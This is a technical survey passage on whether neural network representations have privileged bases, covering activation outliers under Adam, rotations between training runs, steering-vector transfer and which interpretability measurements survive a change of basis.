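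The model's kurtosis was far above 3 in most layers. After a random rotation of the same activations, it was almost exactly 3, so the high kurtosis was specific to the original axes. However, a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the axes are arbitrary, because features aligned with the axes could have Gaussian values.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. Because LayerNorm depends on the axes, they replaced it with a version of RMSNorm with a single gain for the whole vector. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

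Numerical precision was another possible cause. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. But randomly rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, much less than changing the random seed did.

Rounding could still matter during training. To check, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the first, every layer used the same rotation. The activations had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream, but had the usual outliers when rotated back into the layers' coordinates. Apart from rounding, this model is the ordinary one with its stream written in a different basis, so the result is strong evidence that rounding in the stream does not cause outliers.

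In the second model, every read from the stream and every write to it used a different rotation. The model learned equally well but had only slight outliers, mostly in early layers, so large outliers seem to require many layers to share a coordinate system and add to the same coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the preference for particular axes to Adam, the strongest remaining source of axis dependence after they had eliminated other explanations. They did not train a model with a different optimiser and could not rule out another mechanism.

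The equal performance of these models is compatible with *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), which found that Adam trains worse after a random rotation of the parameter space. That experiment mixed all the weights of the network, or all those within a layer, a much larger change than rotating the residual stream. Rotating each layer separately did less harm than rotating everything together. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, found that even a small rotation of the data can make Adam learn a worse decision boundary than gradient descent, when it would have learned a better one without the rotation. The standard axes can therefore help Adam, even though a transformer does not need them for its residual stream.

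### Replacing Adam

The missing experiment is to train the same model with SGD instead of Adam. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, kurtosis rises above 100 under Adam but stays near 3 under SGD with momentum. Both versions reach the same loss, although SGD needs about 16 times as many steps.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient into a random basis, applies Adam there and rotates the update back. Most of their models used RMSNorm with a single gain and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing.

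| Optimiser | Change to the architecture | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | None | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | None | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | None | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | None | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | None | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary softmax | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm with separate gains | 26.7 | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 26.6 | 188.4 |

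The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. With momentum, SGD reached a better perplexity than Adam and still had almost no outliers, so a well-trained model need not have many outliers.

Like Adam, OrthoAdam favors a particular basis, but it uses a random one for each set of weights. This stops the layers from building up large values on the same coordinates, which fits the result Elhage and colleagues got with a different rotation for every read and write.

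The last three rows show that Adam's use of the standard axes is not the only cause. Separate gains, which are part of the architecture, also single out those axes. The effect of the softmax is less obvious. In an ordinary attention head, the attention weights must sum to one, and most of the weight often goes to the first token. In a longer run with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis at later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but at the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone made almost no difference at any position. Only OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together removed most of the outliers in that model.

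*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) supports a role for Adam in producing outlier features, using experiments that kept Adam but changed its settings. Increasing ε, which makes Adam's division more uniform across weights, reduced outliers in a 130-million-parameter transformer. Smaller learning rates also reduced them.

### Directions that matter for the output

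Some recent work uses "privileged" for directions that matter to a model's output, whether or not they lie on axes. In a 2026 post, Guda takes the unembedding vector of the token that a model is about to predict, removes that direction from the activations, and ranks the remaining directions by how much the activations vary along them across prompts.

Guda then applied a fixed random rotation within groups of these directions at every step of text generation in ten instruction-tuned models. Rotating the few most variable directions changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts, and 42.3% of answers changed to a different type of response. With the next group, the text first changed after about five tokens on average, and 8.8% of answers changed type. For 12 random directions, the figures were about 22 tokens and 1.5%.

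These directions do not give the residual stream a preferred set of axes. If we rotate the model, the unembeddings and activations rotate with it, and the procedure finds the same directions in the new coordinates. This is also true of the word directions from the Jacobian lens, which Guda discusses as a related case.

Closeness to the prediction may not explain the results. Guda has not repeated the analysis with the unembedding of a wrong or unrelated token, and acknowledges that the 12 random directions are not a clean control. The most variable directions also account for more of the activation vector, so scrambling them probably moves it further, which could explain part of the difference. Guda also scrambled directions at only one depth, about 70% of the way through each model.

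### A random rotation between training runs

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that separate training runs do not put the same features on the same axes, as they might if training strongly preferred those axes. The study compared nine public runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, and several runs of a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters. The smaller model took sequences of three kinds of brackets as input. At each position, it had to output the bracket's type, the number of brackets still open and whether the nesting was valid so far (correctly nested sequences form a Dyck language).

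McCann's main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sparse sum of learned directions. Its encoder computes how strongly each direction is present, and its decoder adds the directions together. McCann trained an SAE on one run, applied it to another, and measured success by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average.

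In Pythia-70m, explained variance was negative at every site from the third layer's output onwards. McCann then used Procrustes alignment, which finds the orthogonal matrix R that best maps one run's activations onto the other's. Applying R before the same SAE raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. In bracket models with independent starting weights, explained variance was between −1.53 and −0.58 before alignment and between 0.965 and 0.987 after it.

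Good reconstruction does not show that two runs have the same features. In the bracket models, the SAEs also reconstructed random Gaussian noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation that only aligns the covariances could therefore produce much of the recovery.

A more demanding test is whether individual SAE features respond to the same text in both runs. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between their responses was 0.009 to 0.075 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Only 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation, so the rotation explains only part of the difference between runs.

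McCann also trained a separate SAE on each run and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. In intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity was above 0.9. McCann concludes that the decoders match while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But in 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.16, so two dictionaries related by a random rotation should not match this well. The SAEs may all have started from the same random weights, and their decoder directions may have moved little during training. If so, the high similarity is weak evidence about the language models.

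### Steering across runs

McCann also built steering vectors in one run and added them unchanged to the activations of others. In one group of bracket models with the same frozen input and output weights, a vector that shifted the count of open brackets worked almost as well in other runs as in its own, probably because the shared output weights fixed its direction. A vector that suppressed the "invalid" judgement needed about four times the dose there. A third vector, meant to amplify the signal for closing brackets, had no effect in its own run at a low dose but reduced accuracy by 0.183 in others.

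In the Pythia runs, which share no weights, McCann tested steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, each built from 20 sentences per class. The vectors changed the output distribution 1.8 to 10 times as much in other runs as in their own. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but measured it with KL divergence, which captures the size of a change but not its direction. A vector that disrupts the target model at random could give the same result. These experiments show that steering vectors do not keep their effect when applied unchanged to another model, but they do not test whether rotating the vectors first would restore it.

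The basis can also drift within a single run. An SAE trained on layer 3 of one Pythia run at step 3,000 had an explained variance of −0.86 when applied to the same layer at step 143,000. A fitted rotation raised this to 0.73. The rotation was much closer to the identity than the rotations between runs, so the later model had kept part of its earlier coordinate system. McCann tested only one pair of checkpoints for Pythia.

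### Would the tests detect a few privileged coordinates?

McCann concludes that R is indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation, which seems to conflict with the evidence for privileged axes. Three statistics support the conclusion, but two of them could not detect even complete agreement on the axes.

The first is the Frobenius distance between R and the identity, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. For an orthogonal d × d matrix, this distance equals √(2d − 2t), where t is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation, t is close to zero, so the expected distance for d = 512 is about 32. McCann measured an average of 31.99.

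Now suppose that each coordinate in one run corresponded exactly to a single coordinate in the other. The order and signs of the coordinates would still be arbitrary in each run, so R would be a random signed permutation. Its diagonal would also sum to roughly zero, and its distance from the identity would again be about 32.

The second statistic compares R's eigenvalues with those of random rotations. R's eigenvalues are the same in every basis, so we cannot use them to determine whether R maps axes to axes. A permutation moves coordinates in cycles, and a cycle of m coordinates has m eigenvalues spaced evenly around the unit circle. Flipping signs can rotate these eigenvalues around the circle but does not change their spacing.

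A random permutation of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles on average. The cumulative distribution of its eigenvalues then differs from a uniform one by at most about 7/512, or 0.014. McCann used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For a single matrix of this size, the gap would need to be about 0.06 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test would therefore normally fail to distinguish two models whose axes match perfectly, but in a random order, from two models related by a random rotation.

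The third statistic does depend on the axes. McCann searched for the permutation closest to R and found one at a distance of 29.6, with a spread of 0.03 across comparisons. A distance somewhat below 32 is expected even for a random matrix, because the search finds chance matches. But a distance of 29.6 counts against complete agreement on the axes, since the distance would be zero if R were a perfect permutation.

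The test is much less informative about a few shared coordinates. One perfect match would reduce the distance by only about 0.03, and ten by about 0.3. If half of the ten had opposite signs, the reduction would be only about 0.1, because the search did not allow sign flips. Detecting such small reductions would require a precise figure for random matrices of the same size. In Sweeney's comparisons of separately pretrained models, 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable partner, which would be about 3 to 16 coordinates in Pythia-70m. The test could easily miss the lower end of this range.

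Before fitting R, McCann also subtracted the average activation. Kaul and colleagues found that outliers occur in the same coordinates whatever the input, so part of their size is constant, and subtracting the average removes that part.

Most of the evidence is therefore compatible. Outliers show that some axes are unusual within a model, while R describes how two models' coordinates relate. Two runs could each have a few very large coordinates that encode different variables in each run, and the rest of the stream could still differ between runs by something close to a random rotation.

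*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) contradicts the claim that the axes are completely arbitrary. The study gradually rotated the axes of language-model representations and measured how well individual coordinates matched those of another model. The original axes matched better than randomly rotated ones in essentially every comparison, whereas rotating arbitrary axes would make no difference on average. The original axes still matched less well than the best possible axes. The comparisons included two runs of Pythia-160M with different random seeds, and recordings of activity in the language areas of human brains.

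This suggests a weak preference spread over many coordinates, which would not show up in the distance from the identity or in the eigenvalues. McCann's study also has a single author and uses small models, and McCann names models with more than 10 billion parameters as the main remaining test.

### Rotating the axes of neurons

The axes of an MLP's hidden layer are less arbitrary, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Early tests on image classifiers gave conflicting results on whether this makes individual neurons easier to interpret. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions in a hidden layer seemed as meaningful as single neurons, but Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that rotating the axes reduced the number of units that matched recognisable concepts.

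A more recent paper, *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), tests whether separate networks arrive at the same axes. Networks might learn similar subspaces with randomly rotated axes (the "arbitrary basis" hypothesis), or their individual neurons might also respond to similar things (the "convergent basis" hypothesis). The study matched neurons between pairs of image networks while gradually rotating one network's axes. The original axes agreed more than expected by chance, even when the networks had different starting weights, architectures or training images.

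*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) is more sceptical. Two networks can look like reordered copies of each other if the loss stays low as we interpolate between their weights, but the study found that this apparent equivalence disappears when we compare individual neurons. Even if the neurons match better than chance, most may have no close counterpart in the other network.

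According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Khosla and colleagues showed in 2024 that the responses of single units in artificial networks can systematically match those of single units in brains, or of voxels, the small volumes of tissue that a brain scan measures. This is a closer match than two systems containing the same information up to a linear map.

*Contravariance Theory* also offers an explanation. It proves that if two sufficiently minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and their representations are linearly equivalent in adjacent layers, their individual neurons must match. This is plausible for ReLU networks because if invertible linear maps relate both the inputs and the outputs of the neurons in two networks, for every possible input, those maps can only reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive numbers.

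Real networks may not meet these conditions. Two networks with spare neurons can divide the same computation differently, and the inputs in practice may cover only part of the space. This could be why experiments find only partial agreement between neurons, not the complete match the theorem predicts.

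## Which interpretability measurements survive a change of basis

A measurement describes a model's computation only if it gives the same result in every basis that leaves the computation unchanged. How strict this requirement is depends on where we measure. A transformer's residual stream allows rotations, so a measurement there must be unchanged by rotations. For attention keys without RoPE, or for the last layers of two networks with identical predictions, it must be unchanged by every invertible linear map.

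### Directions and readouts

Under an invertible matrix S, feature directions change by S and readouts by (S⁻¹)ᵀ, so their inner products stay the same.

The same matrix S, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), turns the representation (2, 1) into (3, 1). The feature directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), so their cosine rises from 0 to about 0.71. The readout (1, 0) becomes (1, −1) and still returns 2 on the transformed vector, since 3 − 1 = 2. The readout (0, 1) does not change, so the cosine between the two readouts falls from 0 to about −0.71. Comparing feature directions now makes the two variables look similar, while comparing readouts makes them look opposed.

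Researchers often steer a model by adding a probe's weights to its activations. In the original coordinates, this turns (2, 1) into (3, 1), which raises the first variable by one. In the new coordinates, the same starting activation is (3, 1), and steering turns it into (4, 0), which is also (4, 0) in the original coordinates. The first variable rises by two, and the second drops to zero. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting readouts into directions works consistently under all invertible maps, except the rule that sends everything to zero. Converting a readout into a direction requires choosing an inner product, which is an extra assumption.

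Removing a feature by projection has the same problem. To remove the second variable in the original coordinates, we project out the direction (0, 1), which turns (2, 1) into (2, 0). In the new coordinates the direction is (1, 1), and projecting it out of (3, 1) leaves (1, −1). This is (2, −1) in the original coordinates, so the second variable is −1 instead of 0. To remove the variable correctly, we read its value with the transformed readout, which gives 1, and subtract that multiple of the transformed direction. The result is (2, 0) in both coordinate systems.

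### Three classes of measurement

| Largest group that leaves the result unchanged | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Invertible maps | Dimension of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another, accuracy of an unregularised linear probe, canonical correlations, effect of a correctly transformed intervention |
| Orthogonal maps | Cosines, norms, distances, principal components, CKA, accuracy of a probe with an L2 penalty |
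| Signed permutations | Which neurons are most active, attributions to single coordinates, number of non-zero coordinates, accuracy of a probe with an L1 penalty |

Some measurements in the second row, including cosines and CKA, also stay the same when every coordinate is multiplied by the same number, but norms and distances do not. Adding a steering vector of length 8 can therefore be a large change in one model and a small one in another.

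An unregularised probe may use any readout, and every readout in one basis has an exact counterpart in the other, so the best achievable accuracy is the same. An L2 penalty grows with the readout's squared length, which S changes from 1 for (1, 0) to 2 for (1, −1). The same prediction rule therefore incurs twice the penalty in the new basis, and fitting the probe there may produce a different rule. Rotations preserve length, so they do not affect the L2 penalty. They can change an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the entries. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees raises this sum from 1 to 1.41.

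Standardising each coordinate before fitting an L2 probe removes the effect of rescaling the coordinates, but it makes the result depend on rotations. Whitening the activations, so that their covariance matrix is the identity, removes both effects. After whitening, an invertible linear change of basis can change the activations only by an orthogonal map, which doesn't affect the L2 penalty.

Similarity indices for comparing networks differ in the same way. CCA survives any invertible map. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks by asking whether the same pairs of inputs have large inner products in both. For centred activation matrices X and Y, with one row per input, linear CKA is

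‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose four inputs have the representations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and we compare these with their images under S. CCA gives 1 and CKA gives 0.80, although the second representation is only a re-description of the first.

Whether a procedure is invariant to a change of basis depends on all its steps. SVCCA, a variant of CCA, first discards directions in which the activations vary little. As Yao and colleagues point out, stretching the representation can change which directions are discarded, so SVCCA lacks the invariance of CCA.

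A measure that is invariant to every invertible linear map can also be useless. If a network has at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs, and the activation vectors are linearly independent, some invertible map turns them into any other independent set. The CCA similarity between a trained network and random noise is then perfect. A meaningful comparison needs many more inputs than dimensions, or a measure that is invariant to fewer maps.

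Angles and lengths are still facts about the particular model a researcher measured, but as Yao and colleagues note, a more general claim needs evidence that the geometry is stable across training runs.

### Sparsity and additivity in a medical study

Doctors may choose surgery more often for severe fractures, which also heal less well. A statistician estimating the effect of surgery therefore has to adjust for severity, which may be visible only in an X-ray. Schulte and colleagues study how to make this adjustment using a pre-trained network's representation of the X-ray. This requires learning how the treatment and the outcome depend on hundreds or thousands of latent coordinates.

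For n patients, d coordinates and a function with s continuous derivatives, the error of the best general method shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+d)). For s = 2 and d = 1,000, a thousand times more data reduces the error by only about 1%. Statisticians therefore often assume that the function is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions, one for each coordinate. The rate then improves to n^(−s/(2s+1)), and the same extra data reduces the error by a factor of about 16. They also often assume sparsity, meaning that only a few coordinates matter.

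A typical invertible map destroys both additivity and sparsity. For example, z₁² is additive, but with y₁ = z₁ + z₂ and y₂ = z₂ it becomes (y₁ − y₂)², which contains the product y₁y₂. Schulte and colleagues conclude that assuming either property is hard to justify for a representation whose basis is arbitrary. This affects the lasso, which fits linear models with an L1 penalty, and decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time.

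The intrinsic dimension m, the dimension of the smooth surface on which the representations lie, survives a change of basis and can improve the rate to n^(−s/(2s+m)). Yao and colleagues list intrinsic dimension among the quantities that survive only rotations and uniform scaling, but they mean estimates based on distances between neighbouring points. Stretching can change these estimates in a finite sample even though the true dimension stays the same.

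Low intrinsic dimension alone is not enough here, because the adjustment typically needs errors that shrink about as fast as n^(−1/4), which would require 15 derivatives when m = 30. Schulte and colleagues therefore also assume that the function on the surface is built from simpler functions with few inputs each, a structure that neural networks can learn.

### Arbitrary cosines in recommender systems

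Recommender systems often represent each user and each item, such as a film, by a vector, and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their vectors. Engineers measure how similar two items are by the cosine between their vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that these cosines can be arbitrary.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every film and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, all predictions stay the same, but the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. If we instead divide the films' first coordinate by three and triple the users', the cosine is −0.8.

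Whether training rules this out depends on the penalty it uses to prevent overfitting. Steck and colleagues study linear models that approximate a matrix X of users' past choices by XABᵀ, where the rows of B are the item vectors and those of XA the user vectors. They compare two objectives:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖² and ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²).

The first objective contains A and B only through their product, so replacing A by AD and B by BD⁻¹ leaves it unchanged for any invertible diagonal matrix D. The second penalises the sizes of the user and item vectors separately, which fixes the scale of each dimension and leaves only rotations free, so cosines are unique. However, the first objective is equivalent to randomly dropping inputs during training and has given more accurate predictions on new data.

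If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups and fitted 50-dimensional vectors. Three reasonable choices of D gave the same predictions but very different patterns of item similarity. The second objective gave a single pattern, but that pattern isn't guaranteed to reflect the items' meaning best.

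*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective causes the problem. If training forces every item vector to have length one, as in contrastive models such as CLIP, rescaling a dimension generally breaks the constraint. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scales have already changed their directions.

The constraint rules out every rescaling except D = I when the items are varied enough that any other rescaling would change at least one item's length, which is likely for a large catalogue. Bouhsine claims that the items only need to span all dimensions, but that is not enough. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) span the plane and have length one. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length one, but the cosine between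 them rises from 0 to 0.5.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, ask which inner product we should use to compare words in a language model. If we apply an invertible matrix A to every word's unembedding γ and (A⁻¹)ᵀ to every context's representation λ, the next-word probabilities stay the same but the angles between words can change, so we can't use the loss to choose an inner product. The final normalisation in a real transformer rules out many of these maps, but that isn't evidence that the angles between words reflect meaning.

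Park and colleagues propose using a causal inner product, which makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

Finding one directly would require the directions of very many concepts, so the method assumes that the readouts of two separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, learning that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption could fail for words drawn from real text, where French passages might mention men more often.

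The assumption leaves one positive number undetermined for each dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. This is the ordinary inner product after whitening.

The result is the same in every basis because the covariance changes along with the vectors. If the covariance is the identity in our example, S turns it into SSᵀ, whose inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). With this inverse, the transformed directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 0, as they did originally. Multiplying the direction (1, 0) by the inverse gives (1, −1), the readout for the same variable. Park and colleagues use the same kind of multiplication to turn a direction between words into a steering vector for contexts.

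"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For 26 of them, the difference between the vectors for two paired words, such as "king" and "queen", lined up with the direction computed from the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. Adding the steering vector for gender to the representation of "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

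In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that the near-orthogonality is trivial. They examined a follow-up study that used the same inner product for categories such as "animal" and "mammal" in Gemma-2B. After whitening, words for joy were scattered around zero on the axis for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. Categories made of random objects, such as toasters and penguins, gave similar results, as did an untrained model with random unembeddings.

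Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.02 for d = 2,048. Whitening brings word vectors even closer to orthogonal by spreading them as evenly as possible. If a model had as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the words orthogonal regardless of what the model had learned.

Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence for the causal inner product. The exceptions are not much better evidence, because concepts that share words, such as French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, would overlap even if the word vectors were random. The alignment between word pairs is stronger evidence, but mainly for the claim that concepts have directions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides some separate evidence for whitening, reporting that sparse autoencoders trained on unembeddings found no coherent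 features without it.

Ordinary cosines still often reflect meaning in practice. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* offers an explanation based on training. In its model of text, gradient descent tends towards solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, even though the loss does not require this.

Park has since moved away from a single inner product. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that no flat geometry can capture how a model uses its representations. One way to see this is to take a small step δ from λ. The KL divergence between the predictions before and after the step is about ½δᵀCδ, where C is the covariance of the unembeddings weighted by the model's current probabilities. C varies with context and equals the covariance used in 2023 only where the model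 assigns all words equal probability.

The 2026 paper also proposes a way to steer with probes. It adds the probe's weights to the average unembedding under the model's predictions, rather than to λ, and then finds the λ that produces the new average. Both the weights and the average transform like readouts, so their sum has the same meaning in every basis. When such a λ exists, it reaches the desired probe value with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original predictions. In an example that used Gemma-3-4B to change verbs to the third person, ordinary steering moved some probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, whereas the new method moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

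### Gradients of functionally identical networks

Engineers use gradient size to decide which attention heads to remove from a model. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that this method can rank the heads of two functionally identical networks differently. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves the outputs unchanged, but it divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. If both gradients start with length 1, their combined length is 1.41 before the change and 3.02 after a change with c = 3. Another head with a combined gradient length of 2 would therefore rank above this one before the change and below it afterwards.

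Each head can have its own c. Kim proves that we can produce any ranking of the heads this way, as long as no gradient is zero.

In 66 tests on text classifiers, the three heads with the largest gradients before such a change typically included only one of the top three after it. Kim also used gradients to choose 22 heads to remove from each of two versions of a film-review classifier that made identical predictions. Four of the 22 heads differed between the versions. After pruning, one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, which is about chance. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, so it is not a typical result.

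Some compression methods apply such rescalings before pruning. In eight public models that had not been deliberately rescaled, factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance the paired weights. But even the mildest rescalings Kim tested changed some rankings.

A change of basis doesn't affect gradients with respect to the input, such as the pixels of an image, because they depend only on the function. Gradients with respect to activations transform like readouts. A common attribution method multiplies each activation by its gradient. With activations (2, 1) and gradient (1, 0), the scores are 2 and 0. After applying S, the activations are (3, 1), the gradient is (1, −1), and the scores are 3 and −1. The total is 2 in both cases, but how it is divided among the coordinates depends on the basis.

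Kim tested several remedies, including removing each head in turn to measure the effect on the output and balancing the query and key weights before computing gradients. These two gave the same decisions for both versions in every test.

### Measurements that work in any basis

We can often repair a measurement by replacing a fixed unit of length with one computed from the model. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards some of the keys that a language model has stored, and chooses them by their cosines with other keys. Yao and colleagues point out that it can discard different tokens in two functionally identical models. For a model without RoPE, they suggest comparing keys k₁ and k₂ by

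d² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the model's queries q. This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. An invertible change of the keys comes with the opposite change of the queries, so d stays the same.

Sometimes a measurement can be made independent of the basis by reading its result at a different step of the calculation. The Jacobian lens describes a layer by a matrix J, which gives the average effect of the layer's activations on the final layer. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, notes that the residual stream could be rescaled by a different factor at each depth without changing the function the network computes, although a standard transformer would need a scaling factor in its skip connections for this. The size of J depends on these scales, so it does not measure a property of the function. The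 ranking of words does not depend on them, because the lens normalises the vector before computing the words' scores.

Bento looks for properties of attention heads that we can compute from the weights alone. For a model with RoPE, the score between two residual-stream vectors at distance Δ depends on the matrix G(Δ) = W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K, which no permitted change of the head's queries and keys can alter. Bento measures how much this matrix varies with distance:

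ρ = average of ‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖² over Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the context length.

If ρ is zero, the head's scores do not depend on position at any of these distances, whatever the text. A large ρ means only that the head could use position.

Induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next, typically had low ρ. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and a measure of this behaviour was between −0.55 and −0.74. In each model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ, and in TinyLlama they were among the lowest 7%. Many other heads also have low ρ, so identifying induction heads requires further tests.

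The invariance of ρ is also incomplete. Adding the same number to all the scores at one position leaves the attention weights unchanged but can alter ρ, as Bento acknowledges. Absorbing RMSNorm's gains into W_Q and W_K can alter it too, because this rescales the rows and columns of G. Two people could therefore get different values of ρ for the same model unless they agree on how to treat the gains.

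## Fixing the basis with external reference variables

We can fix a model's basis by measuring quantities outside the model and requiring the latent variables to match them. These reference variables can be stimuli, labels, behaviour, or the values that a proposed algorithm would compute.

### Aligning latent variables by regression

The second psychologist describes each student by verbal ability and total ability. Suppose every student also takes a test that directly measures verbal ability and another that directly measures mathematical ability. For each test, regression finds the weighted sum of the two latent variables that best predicts the score. The weights are (1, 0) for the verbal test and (−1, 1) for the mathematics test. These weights are the rows of the matrix that converts the second psychologist's variables back into the first's.

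In general, let the columns of Z hold the latent variables of each student and the columns of R the matching reference values, all with mean zero. Least squares gives

S = RZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹,

and the aligned variables are SZ. If a colleague starts from TZ instead, for some invertible T, the same formula gives ST⁻¹, and the aligned variables are ST⁻¹TZ = SZ. Every starting basis therefore leads to the same variables, with the same units, signs and order.

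S is invertible only if there are K references and none is a linear combination of the others. Each reference must also be close to a weighted sum of the latent variables. Regression returns weights for any reference, even an unrelated one such as the students' shoe sizes, so we have to check the predictions on new data.

### What a few references leave open

Researchers rarely have a reference for each of the K latent variables. If they have m references, a further change of basis T must leave the m matched variables unchanged, which fixes m of T's K rows. The other K − m rows can contain anything that keeps T invertible, so K(K − m) parameters stay free. With 1,000 latent variables, ten references reduce the number of free parameters from 1,000,000 to 990,000.

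Requiring the latent variables to be standardised removes more freedom than this. If the references are standardised too, the only maps still possible are orthogonal maps of the remaining K − m variables. These maps have (K − m)(K − m − 1)/2 free parameters, which is 489,555 in this case.

Suppose K = 2 and we have measured z₁ but not z₂. The first variable must stay z₁, but the second can be az₁ + bz₂ for any a and any non-zero b. So T has rows (1, 0) and (a, b), and T⁻¹ has rows (1, 0) and (−a/b, 1/b).

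The readout for z₁ is (1, 0) in both bases, so the reference fixes it. The feature direction is the first column of T⁻¹, which is (1, −a/b) in the original coordinates, because z₂ must change by −a/b when z₁ rises by one and az₁ + bz₂ stays fixed. Since a can be any number, the feature direction can be (1, s) for any s.

All these directions raise the probe's output by exactly one, but their other effects differ. In the students' example, raising verbal ability by one adds 10 marks in astronomy if mathematical ability stays fixed, and 4 marks if total ability stays fixed. A perfect probe for verbal ability works equally well in both cases, so it does not determine a steering direction. With K latent variables, it leaves K − 1 numbers in that direction free.

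The reverse is true for z₂. Its feature direction is the second column of T⁻¹, (0, 1/b), which is fixed up to scale, but its readout can be almost anything. We can therefore use a good probe for z₁ to find how to change a representation without changing z₁.

We can find the feature direction of z₁ by subtracting the representations of pairs of inputs that differ only in z₁. But we can only judge that nothing else differs if we know what the other variables are.

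### Decoding weights and activation patterns

A probe's weights can be misleading about which neurons carry a variable. Suppose the first neuron's activity is verbal ability plus noise, and the second neuron's activity is the same noise alone. The best readout is (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron's activity removes the noise. The second neuron gets a large weight even though it carries no information about verbal ability on its own.

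The activation pattern is how much each neuron's activity changes on average as the variable rises by one. If the readout w recovers the variable exactly and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the pattern is Σw/(wᵀΣw). In the example, if ability and noise both have variance one, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the pattern is (1, 0). Under a change of basis, the pattern transforms like a feature direction. For a yes-or-no variable, it is the difference between the two classes' average activations. Sadeghi and Becker found this kind of direction better for steering.

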